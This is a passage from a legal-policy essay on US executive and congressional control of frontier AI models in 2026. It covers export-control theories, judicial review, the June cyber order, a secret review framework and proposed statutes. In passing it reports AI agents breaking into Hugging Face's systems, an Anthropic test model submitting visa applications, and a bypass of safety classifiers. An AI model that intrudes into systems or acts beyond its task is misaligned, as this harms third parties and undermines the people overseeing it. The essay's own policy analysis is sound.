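Controlling outputs would come closer to addressing what officials feared. If a model writes information necessary for developing a controlled item, that text is arguably "technology" under the export rules, whoever or whatever produced it. Since 2022 the control list has covered technology used to develop "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing a vulnerability to those who can fix it. Some of Amazon's findings, such as a list of bugs for the program's maintainers, would normally be outside the control, but others, such as working exploit code, might be covered. If Fable 5 gave the Ohio student the source code of a controlled exploit, that could be a deemed export.

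But almost none of a chatbot's outputs contain controlled technology. On this theory, a developer complies by blocking the rare exceptions for all users, which was the purpose of Anthropic's classifiers. To justify a ban on all foreign users, the government has to show that the classifiers fail too often to rely on. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic justification, and it depends on facts that the two sides dispute.

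Only the remote-use theory is as broad as the letter, and it contradicts what BIS had told companies for seventeen years. Asked about grid and cloud computing, where customers run programs on somebody else's machines, BIS (2009) first advised that supplying computing capacity falls outside the EAR. The software trade group BSA (2023) was still citing that advice when BIS considered limits on remote access to chips. A 2011 opinion dealt with a cloud provider's foreign IT staff, and a presentation by Burns (2013) summarized it as saying that these employees pose no problem because the provider isn't an exporter.

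The last of the three opinions fits AI models best. BIS (2014) was responding to a company whose customers used software, with all its features, in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014) reports that BIS did not consider letting people use controlled software only in the cloud to be an export of that software to them. Customers use Fable 5 in the same way, without downloading the model. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the June letter.

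BIS can change its position, and advice to one company about 2014 software doesn't settle the status of a system that can write new exploits. But that objection is about the model's outputs. The model differs from older cloud software in the technical knowledge its outputs might contain, and the regulations can already cover that knowledge when it is controlled.

The student in Ohio is the hardest case for the government. Even if BIS dropped all three opinions, a deemed export would still require a release of technology or source code, and a student typing questions normally sees neither. According to the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence and may need one only for the technology or source code behind it. Commerce therefore had its weakest claim over foreign users inside the United States, yet Anthropic shut down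 the service for everybody because it couldn't identify them.

ECRA's power over the activities of Americans might have suited the government better. It applies even when nothing is exported, and in December 2022 Congress widened it to cover work relating to specific foreign "security" services as well as military and intelligence ones. BIS later proposed rules to use the wider power. Under such a rule, officials could forbid an American company to serve the GRU through any channel, including remote access, but they couldn't exclude all foreigners, because the power concerns specific foreign services.

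### Congress's unfinished bill and the November rule

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority under ECRA to remote access. According to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL, the House had passed the bill once before, and it stalled in the Senate both times. The bill leaves the definition of "export" unchanged and creates a separate category for remote access, according to the column.

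The bill addressed a gap that Chinese companies were using. They could not buy the best American chips, but it appeared they could lawfully rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Rozenshtein reads the House vote as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover foreign use of American cloud services, and Mayer Brown draws the same conclusion.

An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means. Members may vote for a bill to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018. The conduct of BIS is better evidence, because it backed the bill after years of telling companies that the service was outside its rules. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies in *Loper Bright* but still allowed judges to give weight to an agency reading that was consistent over time, and BIS's consistency now favours Anthropic's customers.

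BIS then acted without the bill. Its interim rule, released on 16 November 2026, requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides computing power above a threshold to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s.

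The rule's wording avoids part of the problem the June letter had, because the controlled item is the chip, which crosses a border, and renting out its computing power is the prohibited end use. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs its own licence. That is harder to justify, since the chip doesn't move and nobody new holds it. WilmerHale considers the rule a significant exception to the 2009 advice.

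National Law Review notes that the rule, by its terms, doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported. The rule also doesn't address ordinary customers' use of a finished American model. Five months after the June letter, Commerce wrote the letter's theory into a regulation, but only for hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but it also now maintains that a 2023 rule had already banned some of these rentals. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and BIS reads those words to include chips in a third country when a Chinese company is the main remote user. Companies that had relied on the earlier advice had not been told of this reading. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the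 new rule and directed that it be issued, although the regulations give that power to Commerce.

Congress may still settle the hardware question. Lau and colleagues report that on 1 December lawmakers were circulating language for the annual defence bill that would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced American chips.

### Which claims a court can hear

Most people who object to a federal agency's decision sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is unlawful, procedurally defective or "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it is badly reasoned or ignores the evidence. ECRA removes that option. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), functions exercised under ECRA are exempt from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of Title 5, which include the rules on notice and comment and formal hearings, and the whole chapter on judicial review.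 The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, although ECRA separately keeps much licensing information confidential.

So the evidence that the bypass was minor might not help much in court. Anthropic's comparison tests and the security experts' letter would strongly support an argument that Commerce reasoned badly, but Congress has ruled out that argument.

A company could still challenge an export-control order on constitutional grounds, because the Supreme Court won't read a statute to bar such claims unless Congress has been very explicit. The company could argue that it had no fair chance to respond, that officials were punishing it, or that the order violated its free-speech rights.

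A company can also argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, or entirely outside their powers, but judges have made such claims extremely difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow Commerce to put it on an export blacklist over human-rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had shown no clear violation of the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that an ultra vires claim requires an agency to have violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and said such claims rarely succeed.

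A judge who thought Commerce had misread the word "export" might therefore still leave the letter in place. Legion LegalTech would have a better chance with provisions that look like outright limits, such as the ban on controlling informational materials or the requirement to identify a technology before controlling it.

The third route is to disobey the order and contest the penalty. ECRA keeps the ordinary hearing procedures for civil penalties, and in a criminal trial prosecutors would have to prove that an export took place. Few general counsels would recommend testing a legal theory this way. If Commerce lifts an order quickly, as it did in June after eighteen days, it can ask the court to dismiss any remaining suit as moot.

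### The major-questions argument

Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal. The same doctrine could be used against the June letter, in which Commerce claimed a power to decide who may use a product with hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of the export laws. Congress had been debating a bill to grant a similar power but had not passed it.

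Defenders of the letter can reasonably reply that ECRA is a national-security statute, that Congress made it broad on purpose, and that its section on emerging technologies expressly mentions letters to individual companies. Commerce therefore did not rely on an obscure power in an old law. The letter also covered only two models from one developer. In 2025 Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

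The Court came close to that question in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), which held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied partly on the major-questions doctrine, even though the case involved foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, so neither view of its reach had five votes.

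The major questions doctrine is probably a supporting argument here, because tariffs are a tax, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, whereas presidents have run export controls under broad delegations for generations. *Learning Resources* is more useful for its reading of the statute, in which six justices refused to read "regulate" to include a power that Congress had usually granted in other words. A court could read "export" in the same way without asking how important AI is. The challenge would still have to overcome the limits on *ultra vires* claims, which require more than an ordinary misreading of the statute.

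### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

If ECRA fits poorly, the government might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute at issue in the tariff case, *Learning Resources*. Once the President has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he can prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act doesn't require an export, so it covers remote use by foreigners more easily than ECRA does. *Learning Resources* left intact the power to block transactions.

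The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has two drawbacks for officials. Section 1702(b) contains the original exception for informational materials, which two federal judges relied on in 2020 when they halted Commerce's restrictions on TikTok. Agencies that carry out an emergency order are also not generally exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could challenge their reasoning. The emergency statute is a fairly strong basis for cutting off named foreign adversaries, a weaker one for excluding every foreigner, and no basis for controlling purely American use.

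The Defense Production Act is a weak basis for controlling access to a model. It lets the President require companies to fill defence orders first, allocate materials and services for national defence, and collect information from industry. President Biden used the information-gathering power in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs. But the Act is mainly meant to get companies to supply things. The President can use the priority and allocation powers to control general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence. A model that can serve millions of people at once is hard to describe as scarce, and the complaint about Fable 5 was that too many people could use it.

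## The case for executive action

Supporters of executive control over frontier AI argue that the President and his agencies are better placed than Congress to decide who may use a dangerous model, because they can act within days, read the intelligence and quickly reverse a mistake. They can hold this view without defending the June letter, and even if they agree that export-control law fits an AI model badly. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788), writing that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any larger body. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislators and judges learn too little, too late, to manage a crisis, so they leave it to the president, whom public opinion and elections restrain more than the law does.

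### Why leave it to the President

The administration's own change of mind illustrates the argument from speed. Trump repealed President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. By 5 May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and Trump signed his order on 2 June. A one-page summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) attributes the order to such models' ability to find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced seven weeks after the order.

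Speed also matters after the first decision, because new findings keep arriving. In early December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), and it did not have to wait for a bill to do so.

One argument for executive action is the need for secrecy. To judge how much a model would help an attacker, evaluators need to know what attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies know the most about that. Publishing the test would show foreign intelligence services which targets and techniques worry American officials, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to classify the test and let the NSA run it. But members of the congressional intelligence committees read classified material too,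 and Congress could require a secret test in a public statute. The statute could also set out the power to restrict a model, the time limit on that power and the right of appeal without revealing any secrets to foreign services.

Defenders can add that the gravest dangers are foreign, such as a Chinese or Russian military unit using an American model to attack a power grid. The President commands the armed forces, directs the intelligence agencies and conducts diplomacy, so he would have to handle such an attack whatever Congress had written. This is true, but those roles don't give him power over a private company at home. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The same limit helps explain why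 Trump made his June order voluntary and why Commerce based its letter on a statute.

The last premise is that Congress may choose the wrong rule and then be unable to change it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. A mistake could also slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said, "The risk of not being first is high." Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* also reports the administration's view that excessive regulation could undermine American competitiveness against China. In late May, David Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" in a post quoted by CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

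A president can withdraw a bad order in an afternoon, but a bad statute may outlast the technology it was written for. This is a strong argument against fixed numbers in a statute, but a weaker one against a statute that lets an agency adjust them, as most of the serious bills would to some degree. Flexibility also has drawbacks, as the history of the June order shows.

### The order of 2 June, section by section

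Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that he worried the order would dull America's technological edge. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. The President cut the maximum review period by two-thirds in less than two weeks. Defenders can call this adaptability, but he did not publicly explain why 30 days is long enough to test a model, and he had listened to the people whose models officials would be testing.

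In Section 1 of the White House order, which sets out its purpose, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises national security questions that agencies need to coordinate on.

Section 2 is mostly about defending computers. Within 30 days, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems. It was also to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. The order provides for early access because, if a model can find thousands of bugs, defenders want to use it before attackers do.

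The rules on frontier models are in the three parts of section 3. Under 3(a), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop the classified cyber test and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA applies that threshold after consulting other officials. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see why its model is covered. The test measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

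Section 3(b) of the order called for officials to work out with developers the voluntary framework for early government access and the choice of trusted partners. The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Officials can examine the model and give advice, but section 3 gives them no power to fail it or extend the review.

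The disclaimer in section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing new models. It limits only what officials may do on the basis of section 3, and section 5(a) preserves any authority that an agency has by law. The Commerce Department already had its export-control powers, so its letter to Anthropic ten days later did not contradict the order. A developer could not enforce the disclaimer either, because section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable in court.

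In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. This is the least disputed part, and it punishes misuse without restricting anyone's access beforehand.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA's parent department is therefore a customer for the models the NSA assesses. Being a customer may improve the assessments, since people who use a tool learn what it can do, but it also gives the department reasons to want early access that are unrelated to public safety.

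The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees possible gaps in the scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to identify the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it builds "significant institutional architecture".

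### The framework that officials finished and kept private

On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not release the text, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), even though Trump had ordered officials to classify only the testing process. The official defended this by saying the administration doesn't have to share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified.

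*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the text at the White House the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones. Outsiders know about the contents only from people at or near those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The last two terms are not clearly defined, so a developer that has seen the framework may still need to ask whether its model is covered.

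Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies are to hand over a model when it is as close to launch-ready as possible, and that a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access for "employees", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework contains a real security rule for use inside the company. This matters because in July OpenAI's agents, some running on an unreleased model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the review happens when a model is nearly finished, which is late for a danger that can arise during testing.

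The framework leaves out open-weight models, and its text rules out any reading that would restrict them once released. This makes some sense because nobody can recall published weights. The framework also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Officials were already reconsidering the exemption when they presented it, and told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). This is the kind of quick correction that defenders of executive action have in mind. But smaller developers of open models had to plan around a rule they hadn't read and a possible change that officials hadn't decided on.

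Officials have not named the trusted partners either, so a bank or hospital that wants to test its defences with a new model doesn't know whom to ask. It was unclear whether allied governments would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter as ARI (2026), and groups that seldom agree, such as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might withhold parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted the standards, structure and operating details published. They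 also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

The need for secrecy justifies hiding the test questions, and perhaps where officials store a model, but it isn't an adequate reply to this letter, because a foreign spy would learn little from knowing how a company applies for review or how officials choose partners. A better defence, which would have been reasonable for a few months, is that the framework was new and officials wanted to try it before committing to a text.

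### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a report by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and presented it as self-regulation. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, did not sign.

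The June order is about what outsiders might do with a model's hacking ability, while the Accord is largely about whether a company can control its own models. Officials made this shift in focus within four months, after the summer's incidents.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials chaired by Clayton. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Trump wants it to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

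The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out the government's role. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its leaders commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cyber risks, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late, and the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)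 reports that the Force will consider how the government can respond better to incidents under its existing authorities.

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, and he has pointed to finance as an example. *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* in El Cronista cites his remark that the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models together with the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may also let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The comparison is useful, but it supports a statute at least as much as executive action. FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, can fine and expel them because Congress provided for such bodies in securities law, and the SEC reviews its rules. Without a statute, a self-regulatory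 body for AI could expel a member but couldn't stop it from selling its model.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
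- Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the Accord.

These dates make the Accord easier to judge, because outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor. Each company hires its own auditor, and it is less clear what the auditor must test and who gets to read the results.

### Licensing by another name

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The June letter makes the charge plausible. Section 5 of the order had left export controls available to Commerce, which soon used them against Anthropic. Any developer that officials now invite to a voluntary review knows this. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework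 relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Hashim and colleagues, who favour stronger federal rules, similarly write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

If this is right, developers in the voluntary scheme bear the main burden of a licence without its usual protections. Unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, they have no right to see the criteria, get an answer within a set time, receive a refusal in writing or appeal against it.

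The best reply is that voluntary cooperation is often backed by a power to compel, and that this is usually sensible. For example, many companies voluntarily notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States of a sale to a foreign buyer, because the President can undo a deal that the Committee hasn't reviewed. The companies get certainty, and the government hears about risky deals early without having to license every sale. On this view, the June letter was an exceptional use of a reserve power against one company, and Commerce withdrew it after eighteen days. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate, since the NSA may know of attacks that they don't.

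Unlike the AI scheme, however, the Committee works under a statute in which Congress set out its powers and a time limit for each stage. A company whose deal has been cleared can normally rely on the clearance. Nothing known about the August framework gives a developer that assurance. Anthropic had shown Fable 5 to officials before its release, but that did not protect it.

The objection is largely right for American companies with the most capable closed models, but wrong for open-weight models and probably for ordinary closed ones. This weakens the argument about competition with China, because the pressure falls on leading American developers and not on Chinese ones. If a developer declined the review, released a covered model and heard nothing from Commerce, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary. But outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case because officials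 keep the threshold secret.

### Stopgap or permanent arrangement

Some defenders of executive action argue that the President should act until Congress does. Others think executive control will always work better than a standing statute, so Congress should not legislate on the subject.

The argument from speed supports a stopgap. When Mythos Preview appeared, there was no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, and waiting for one would have left a serious risk unmanaged. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order while complaining that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). But the argument weakens as Congress gets more time. It weakens further when the President contributes to the delay, because an administration that would veto a bill can't cite the lack of one as its reason for acting alone.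 Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but overriding a veto would take 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House.

A stopgap should also have an end date and leave Congress something to work with. The June order has no expiry date. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) think the order's framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Several months of trial reviews would teach legislators a lot about how long testing takes and what it finds, but they can't learn much from a framework that the White House won't publish, which was one of the complaints in the September letter. The Force could still change this. Clayton has said it will look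 at what Congress could do, and it has until February to make recommendations.

Executive action is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. Its defenders would have to show that secrecy and adaptability favor it even over a statute with a classified test and thresholds that officials could change. Posner and Vermeule's theory doesn't support the present framework either. They rely on public opinion to restrain a president, and they recommend transparency and independent commissions as ways for him to earn trust, but voters can't judge this framework because they have never seen it.

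A permanent executive scheme would also need Congress to fund it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for its clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

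## The case for a standing statute

Only Congress can create and fund an independent federal authority to test AI models. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank at New York University, says in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that Congress has been "missing in action" on this subject. Supporters of a standing statute also argue that elected legislators should grant officials the power to take a product away from hundreds of millions of users. They say the law should specify in advance what could trigger that power, apply to competing companies on the same terms, let companies dispute the evidence, and stay in force when the presidency changes hands.

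The case for a standing statute doesn't depend on the June letter having been a mistake. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) takes no position on how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. He objects that officials were caught by surprise and improvised with export law, and that Anthropic got no due process. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress (2026) even says that another administration might have done much the same.

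### A grant of power from Congress

The Center for American Progress says that President Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. That is accurate for the August framework, which no statute mentions, but more doubtful for the June letter, which the government issued as an export-control measure. Rozenshtein thinks the letter's legal basis is plausible but still wants Congress to act if Washington is going to switch models on and off. The legislators who passed ECRA in 2018 had not considered whether a Commerce Secretary should be able to shut down an online service, so their vote is weak evidence of whether the public's representatives want him to have that power.

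Bullock also thinks Congress should start building a regulator now, because a regulator needs years to gain expertise and AI may call for serious federal regulation within ten years, possibly within two. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. It would also have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no regulatory role.

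But Congress may legislate badly, and Bullock's own verdict on that draft is good evidence of the danger. He calls it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but "net-negative" as written. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, and Bullock expects courts to apply it to any state law that works mainly by changing how developers build models. The draft would almost certainly have displaced Texas's ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It also let CAISI penalise a company for not hiring an auditor, but didn't clearly specify what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate.

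Congress may also do nothing. Bullock replies that the executive branch will then keep handling the risks case by case, on doubtful authority. That has been a fair prediction since June, and it is a good answer to anyone who opposes a statute because they want no federal control at all. But it doesn't justify a bad bill, because a weak federal law that also cancelled stronger state laws could leave the public less protected than it is now. To prevent this, Anthropic proposes that Congress displace state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the one Anthropic recommends, and only for the specific functions the federal law covers.

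### A standard that companies can read beforehand

Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that companies can't plan around a secret standard. The council would let officials classify some details of their tests but not the criteria that make a company subject to a restriction.

Anthropic had published a proposed standard two days before the letter arrived. Anthropic (2026) called it the Advanced AI Framework and released it on 10 June alongside an essay by its chief executive. The framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company would have to:

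- test its models for four risks, namely biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
- publish the results, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months;
- give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models, and let the evaluator publish a review;
- protect its weights and systems against outsiders and its own staff.

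A government agency could then act in four situations: the company has not published the required reports, its evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, the evaluator did not get enough time or access, or an assessment finds that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these as options for legislators to combine. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can stop unsafe aircraft from flying.

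In the strictest version, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. Under that rule, Amazon's warning in June would not have been enough, and officials would have needed an assessment finding that Fable 5, even with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The rule sensibly protects against acting on a weak tip, but it would work badly if an intelligence agency knew of an attack that neither the company nor its evaluator had heard of.

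The standard is also less exact than it looks, because Anthropic defines catastrophic risk partly by "significant death, injury, or damage" without giving a number. A company would know who decides and which documents they use, which is much more than Anthropic knew on 12 June, but it could still only guess at the threshold.

### Keeping the rules current

A published standard may still be out of date, as Amodei concedes in a footnote. He writes that he learned from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that, with a fixed list, requirements of little importance can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. Legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. He now considers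 the dangers definite enough for binding rules, but his own list of four risks may have the same problem, since it was also written early in the technology's development.

One way for Congress to deal with this is to state the purpose and criteria in the statute and let an agency set the threshold and change it by regulation. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and suggests that a measure of what models can do might later replace the count of operations.

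Bullock's example of what happens without delegation is an Illinois law that requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't expressly let any agency define them. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, because the companies they audit pay them. An agency with power to make rules could set minimum standards and revoke licences. California's disclosure law has a related weakness. In Bullock's account, xAI complies by publishing a bare, general document, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

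Delegation restores some of the discretion that a statute is meant to limit. Congress can reduce this problem by defining the delegated power precisely and requiring the agency to explain each change.

A duty of periodic review is weaker, because an agency can review the rules and change nothing. The duty is more useful if the agency must publish its reasons whether it keeps or changes a threshold.

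The bluntest device is a sunset clause, which ends a law or a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. This forces legislators to review the law, but they may miss the deadline. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share data about attacks, was set to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress temporarily revived it about six weeks later in the bill that ended a government shutdown. The lapse of the export statute that preceded ECRA had a worse effect, because it left presidents running export controls with less direction from Congress.

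A drafter who wanted both restraint and safety could put an expiry date on officials' power to block models and make companies' duty to test their models permanent. When the power expires, officials have to return to Congress and defend how they used it. If the testing duty also expired, a company that dislikes testing would only have to help delay the renewal.

These devices deal fairly well with outdated thresholds and test methods. They are less useful against a danger outside the listed risks. To cover such a danger, Congress would have to pass another law or let the agency add risks itself. If the agency could add risks, companies would again be unable to tell what might count against them.

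### Equal treatment and the charge of capture

The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how the secret framework could allow unequal treatment. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. The think tank doesn't allege that either has happened.

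Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable covered models to the same standards and to ignore anything unrelated to their risks or evaluation record. Officials could still enforce such a rule selectively, but a company could cite it in court.

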